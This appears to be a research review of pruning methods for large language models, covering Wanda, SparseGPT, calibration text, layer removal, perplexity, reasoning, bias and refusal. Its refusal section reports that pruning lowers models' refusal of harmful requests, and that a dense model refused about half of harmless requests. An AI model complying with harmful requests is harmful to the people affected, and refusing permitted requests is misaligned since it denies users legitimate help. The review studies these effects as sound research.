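Engineers can repeat an image classifier's full training after each round of pruning, but retraining a large language model usually costs too much. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) estimates that halving Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and retraining the result to imitate the original took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 processors. Removing half of the model's weights without retraining took 41 seconds with one method and about four minutes with another. In most of the evidence on language models, the surviving weights therefore stay close to their trained values, so this evidence bears on the extrapolation question.

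### Scoring weights by their size and their input

Magnitude pruning works badly on large language models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects this to a few internal signals that are about 100 times as large as the others in models with roughly 6 billion weights or more. A small weight on one of these signals can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere.

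Their method, Wanda, therefore scores the weight from input *j* to neuron *i* by its size times the norm of its input:

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂.

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared input values over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the calibration data, 128 passages of web text. Wanda compares only weights that lead into the same neuron and removes the same share of weights from each neuron. At 50% sparsity, it reduced LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2%, while magnitude pruning reduced it to 46.9%. SparseGPT, an earlier method that also adjusts the surviving weights to keep each layer's output close to the original, reached 54.9%.

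Wanda also avoids one of the scale problems of magnitude pruning. If the weights into a ReLU neuron double and those out of it halve, Wanda's scores for the outgoing weights stay the same, because each weight halves while its input doubles. The scores for the incoming weights all double, so their order doesn't change. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Induction for Accurate Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models*, rescaled and shifted the internal signals of OPT-1.3B in ways that preserve its function, then removed half the weights. The rescaling cut the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 1,713 to 26 with magnitude pruning, but only from 18.4 to 18.3 with Wanda.

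But Wanda's scores depend on the calibration text. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and 0.2, and the norms of these inputs on the calibration text are 1 and 4. The scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so at 50% sparsity Wanda removes the larger weight. If the second norm is 1 when the model is used, the scores become 0.5 and 0.2. Each score is the size of the error from removing that weight alone, so Wanda's choice causes an error of 0.5, while removing the other weight would have caused an error of 0.2.

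A difference like this can arise just from how often an input is active. If the input is equally strong whenever it is active, its norm grows with the square root of its frequency, so an input active on 16% of calibration tokens and 1% of tokens in use would have norms of 4 and 1. If that input responds to legal language, for example, pruning a neuron after calibrating on contracts would keep it and remove an input that matters more elsewhere.

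### The effect of calibration text

*GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) measured how much importance rankings change with the text used to compute them. It ranked whole neurons instead of single weights, using samples from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, which consists largely of newspaper articles. Two samples from the same collection gave nearly the same ranking, with a median correlation of 0.98. Switching collections lowered the correlation to 0.62. Some neurons kept their rank, while others moved a long way.

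The pruning method groups neurons with similar weights and similar changes in rank, then compares neurons only within a group. Where the first collection gives an unreliable ranking, the method uses scores from whichever collection ranks the neurons more consistently. It also learns how much of each group to remove. With half of the model removed, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 61, compared with 262 under a version of Wanda that removes whole neurons and attention heads. Average accuracy on seven commonsense tests was 5.65 percentage points higher.

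The perplexity result probably overstates the benefit of better rankings, because Liu and colleagues measured perplexity on the same two text collections that the method uses to learn how much to prune. The accuracy gain is better evidence, because it comes from other tasks. Compared with FLAP, another pruning score, the method also kept less of the 20% of groups with the least stable rankings (34.9% versus 43.7%) and more of the rest. The same dense model can therefore yield masks that favour different neurons, depending on how many kinds of text the engineer uses.

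von Rad and colleagues tested the effect on particular abilities. They pruned two models to 50% with SparseGPT, once with ordinary web text and once with examples from the training sets of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and ARC (science questions). MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.

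| Model and calibration text | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 61.4% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 30.2% |
| Pruned, web text | 48.3% | 71.7% | 36.9% | 8.4% |
| Pruned, reasoning examples | 56.9% | 70.9% | 55.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, dense | 71.8% | 80.4% | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Pruned, web text | 66.7% | 75.4% | 74.9% | 43.2% |
| Pruned, reasoning examples | 66.1% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 59.0% |

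Calibrating on the reasoning examples mostly improved the pruned Llama model, with large gains on two tests and almost no loss on HellaSwag. For Qwen, it raised the MATH-500 score by 15.8 points and lowered the HellaSwag score by 4.2. The two pruned Qwen models have the same parent and the same sparsity, so these differences are good evidence that calibration text affects what pruning preserves. The effect may be narrow, however, since the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that was not in the calibration data, changed only from 28.2% to 27.3%.

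### What perplexity can and cannot reveal

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the next token of real text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/61 would have a perplexity of 61. The fall from 262 to 61 means that the correct token received 4.3 times as much probability, on a geometric average. The model was still badly damaged. By comparison, von Rad and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.58 for dense LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text.

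A large rise in perplexity indicates general damage, but two models with equal perplexity can have different preferences. Suppose half of the tokens in a text depend on remembered facts and half on earlier sentences. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 when it depends on a fact and 0.02 when it depends on context. The other does the reverse. Both have a perplexity of 10, although the first relies on memory and the second on context. Perplexity also ignores which wrong tokens gain probability. The divergence between the dense and pruned models' outputs would include those tokens, but it wouldn't identify which preference had changed.

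Perplexity can rank pruned models in the wrong order. For Qwen-3-32B at 50% sparsity, von Rad and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.9 with SparseGPT and 8.7 with Wanda, compared with 7.0 for the dense model. The SparseGPT version had better perplexity than the Wanda version but scored 0.8% on GSM8K, compared with 72.6% for Wanda. A result that extreme may come from a formatting failure or a faulty run.

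### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning removes whole layers, or blocks, of a transformer. Each block adds an update to a running representation of the text:

*h*_ℓ = *h*_(ℓ−1) + *f*_ℓ(*h*_(ℓ−1)).

Removing block ℓ deletes the second term, so the next block's input differs from its inputs during training, and the error can grow through the remaining blocks. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs*, replaced the missing update with a linear function of *h*_(ℓ−1), fitted to a few hundred calibration samples. They removed 25% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using several rules to choose the blocks. The unpruned model averaged 71.0% accuracy on seven tests.

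| Rule for choosing blocks | Pruned | Pruned, with linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| Similarity of a block's input and output | 57.2% | 61.6% |
| Reverse order | 43.3% | 59.1% |
| Gradient-based score | 43.3% | 59.0% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 37.8% | 39.4% |

The correction regained almost 16 points for two of the rules. A linear function can reproduce only a small part of what a block computes, so much of that loss was probably general damage, meaning that later blocks still worked but received unfamiliar inputs. With the last rule, the correction hardly helped, which suggests that the removed blocks did something a linear function can't replace. On Vicuna-7B with the perplexity rule, the correction lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

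Average accuracy can also hide the loss of particular abilities. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and tested six abilities. In every model, function calling (writing a correct instruction for another program) fell to at most 5% of its original score, and maths to at most 7%. Llama-3.2-1B lost only two of its 16 blocks, yet its function-calling score fell to zero, while it kept 43% of its score for following instructions.

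Such a collapse can happen without a change of preference. Suppose a function call needs 20 correct tokens in a row. If pruning lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99% to 90%, the chance of a correct call falls from 82% to 12%. A multiple-choice question that depends on a single token would hardly be affected. In fact, pruned Llama-3.2-1B produced a readable call, right or wrong, for only 6% of the prompts.

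Brief retraining restored much of the lost performance. After retraining on a million tokens of text generated by the dense model, Llama-3.2-1B recovered to 88% of its original score on function calling and 38% on maths. With 4.48 million tokens, maths reached 58%. The quick recovery of function calling suggests that the pruned model still had most of what that task requires. But the training prompts closely resembled the tests, so recovery on other tasks might be smaller.

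The location of the removed weights also affects which abilities survive. Von Rad and colleagues compared two half-size versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, both retrained to imitate the dense model. The version with fewer layers was better on MMLU (60.9% vs. 58.0%) but much worse on GSM8K (30.0% vs. 51.6%). General damage alone would not explain why each model did better on a different test. Multi-step problems like those in GSM8K may need many successive layers, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

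### Recalling facts, reading the prompt and reasoning

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) distinguished facts stored in a model's weights from information supplied in the prompt. They used SparseGPT to prune OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, and recorded the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within a relative 5% of the dense model's.

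| Task | Greatest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Answer questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Answer with a supporting passage (two datasets) | 50% and 60% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |

The last task resembles the cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture suggest different objects. A passage gives a made-up answer to a question whose true answer the model may have learned, and the model scores a point for following the passage. The model still tended to follow the passage after pruning to 70%. Accuracy doesn't show whether that tendency became stronger, because it counts answers from memory and other mistakes alike as wrong. The prompt also included an example of answering from the passage, so the test measured whether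 the model could follow the passage when shown how, not whether it would do so without an example.

Smaller dense models, trained separately, showed the same gap between recalling facts and using the prompt. Pruned models therefore seem to lose facts because they have fewer weights, regardless of which connections remain. They lose stored information rather than gain a new inductive bias, although a model with fewer facts may come to depend more on its prompt.

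von Rad and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that knowledge survives pruning best. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on five knowledge tests and 40% on three reasoning tests. These percentages ignore guessing. Random answers to four-option questions score 25%, so a pruned model that knew nothing would still keep a good part of the dense model's score. With the guessing rate subtracted from each test, the model kept about 72% of its knowledge score and 17% of its reasoning score (counting a below-chance result on GPQA as zero). The gap between knowledge and reasoning is therefore real, and wider than the published scores suggest.

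Looking at the tests separately resolves most of the contradiction with Jin and colleagues. Two of the five "knowledge" tests measure common sense, for example by asking the model to choose a plausible ending for a story. On MMLU, the broadest test of academic knowledge of the five, the model kept only 43% of its advantage over guessing, the smallest share on any of them. Recognizing the right answer in a list may also be easier than recalling it. Jin and colleagues' prompt tasks involve copying an answer or learning a simple rule, which takes much less multi-step reasoning than solving a maths problem.

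Von Rad and colleagues pruned only the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B, only the other main weights, only the first half of the layers, or only the second half. In each case, the model kept at least 93% of its knowledge score but at most 21% of its reasoning score, so the reasoning loss did not come from one damaged region. Because errors accumulate over the steps of a solution, general damage could explain this pattern even if pruning does not specifically target reasoning.

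Correcting for guessing also changes the comparison between languages. Pruning with Wanda reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60.3% to 45.1% in ten languages with plenty of training text, and from 47.5% to 31.8% in five with less, including Swahili and Yoruba. von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in the second group across compression methods. But if accuracy is measured from the 25% expected by guessing, the pruned model kept 57% of the original's score in the first group and 30% in the second. The same correction gives a larger proportional loss in the second group for all eight pruned versions of the study's two main models. Calibrating on mostly English text could be part of the cause, but the study did not compare it with multilingual calibration.

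### Social bias and truthfulness

BBQ is a set of three-option questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions lack enough information for any answer except "unknown". At 50% sparsity with Wanda, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 50.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 79.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These falls don't show whether the pruned models favour stereotyped answers in particular.

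Suppose a dense model answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and gives 12 stereotyped answers and 8 that go against the stereotype. A pruned model answers only 50 correctly. If 30 of its errors are stereotyped and 20 go against the stereotype, the ratio is the same as before, and the model has only become less accurate. If the split is 45 to 5, its errors have also shifted toward the stereotype. von Rad and colleagues report only accuracy on BBQ, so their result for Llama could reflect either case. Pruning damaged that model generally, which makes the first explanation plausible.

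Their separate fairness score has a similar problem, because a model might score as fairer when it is so damaged that its answers no longer show consistent preferences. With SparseGPT, Llama kept 71% of its fairness score at 50% sparsity but 90% with 2:4 sparsity, a more restrictive pattern that keeps at most two of every four neighbouring weights. The 2:4 model was worse at almost everything else.

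Evidence from models that keep their accuracy would be more convincing. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which transformers retaining 70% or fewer of their weights developed gender, racial and religious biases even when the performance loss seemed insignificant. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still describes the effect of compression on social bias as an open question. It cites two direct comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantization (storing weights at lower precision), but also a study of speech models in which one kind of pruning reduced bias. The effect seems to depend on the method, and *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) tries to use this by accounting for social bias both when choosing which weights to prune and when adjusting the remaining weights.

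Truthfulness behaves more like a general ability. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found that models that kept more of their performance also kept more of their truthfulness. With Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B kept 89% of its truthfulness score at 50% sparsity and 56% at 2:4 sparsity. Safety scores had almost no correlation with performance (−0.04), so safety is a better place to look for effects of compression that are separate from the general loss of performance.

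### Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually late in training. When pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90% of its knowledge score but only 77% of its safety score, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score and all of its safety score. An overall decline can't easily explain why Qwen lost more of its safety behaviour, since it kept more of its knowledge. However, the safety score combines several tests, and on the one that tries to trick the model, the automatic judge agreed with people on only 8 of the 13 answers the researchers checked.

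Comparing models that had different parts removed at the same rate gives more direct evidence. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat accepted 35.3% of the requests it should have refused after an existing method pruned it at a ratio of 0.3. Protecting the parts linked to refusal reduced this to 21.6%. Pruning can also be used to strengthen refusal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights that contributed to unsafe answers, and the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well as before, so it seemed to still understand them. This looks like a shift in a trained preference, though a refusal rate on harmful prompts alone can't rule out that the model refuses everything more often.

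Dhoka and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal. Their four small models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before block removal and 29% to 51% afterwards. General damage to the models probably explains some of this drop, because the detector searches for standard refusal phrases and would count a garbled answer as compliance.

Dense Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. The researchers retrained the same pruned version of it on different mixtures of text. When the mixture included examples of refusal, the model again refused more than half of the harmless requests. When it had none, the model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The two retrained versions had similar average scores across the six abilities, so they differed in preference rather than competence. Both had lost the same blocks, so the retraining data caused the difference.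 Brief retraining can therefore restore a model's skills without restoring its refusals.

### From older models to current ones

Many pruning methods were developed on 2023 models with about 7 billion weights, and larger models of that generation tolerated pruning better. Sun and colleagues found that pruning half the weights with Wanda lowered average accuracy by 5.8 points for LLaMA-7B but only 0.3 points for LLaMA-65B. Larger models also tolerate pruning better in newer families. Pruning half the weights with Wanda reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 69% to 12% for Qwen-3-1.7B, from 88% to 63% for the 8-billion version and from 89% to 79% for the 14-billion version.

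However, pruning can harm newer models more than older ones of the same size. Von Rad and colleagues report that Wanda raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-70B from 3.12 to 3.91, or 25%, and that of LLaMA-3-70B from 2.59 to 5.01, or 93%. This may be because developers train newer models on much more text, so they have fewer dispensable weights. If so, a sparsity that was safe for an older model may be too high for its successor. The perplexity of Qwen-3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, rose only from 6.09 to 6.23.

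The ranking of pruning methods can also change from one model to another. In *CoCurve*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and groups of neurons from newer models without retraining them. With 20% removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the structured version of Wanda averaged 51.7% on 12 tasks, compared with 46.2% for random removal. On Mistral-Small-24B, random removal did slightly better, at 57.7% compared with 56.6%. With half of either model removed, even the best method scored under 35%, only a few points above random removal. Improvements at that level, like the fall in perplexity from 262 to 61 in LLaMA2-7B, may therefore be weak evidence about the inductive bias of pruned models that people would actually use.

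The order in which abilities fail is more consistent than the size of the losses. Multi-step reasoning declined more than multiple-choice knowledge in both of von Rad and colleagues' main models and in two smaller ones, and maths was among the worst-affected abilities in all four of Dhoka and colleagues' models. Developers now train models to reason at length and to call other programs, so tests based on short answers would miss much of the damage. The largest models in these experiments have 70 billion weights, so the results can't show how pruning would change a much larger model's refusals or social biases.
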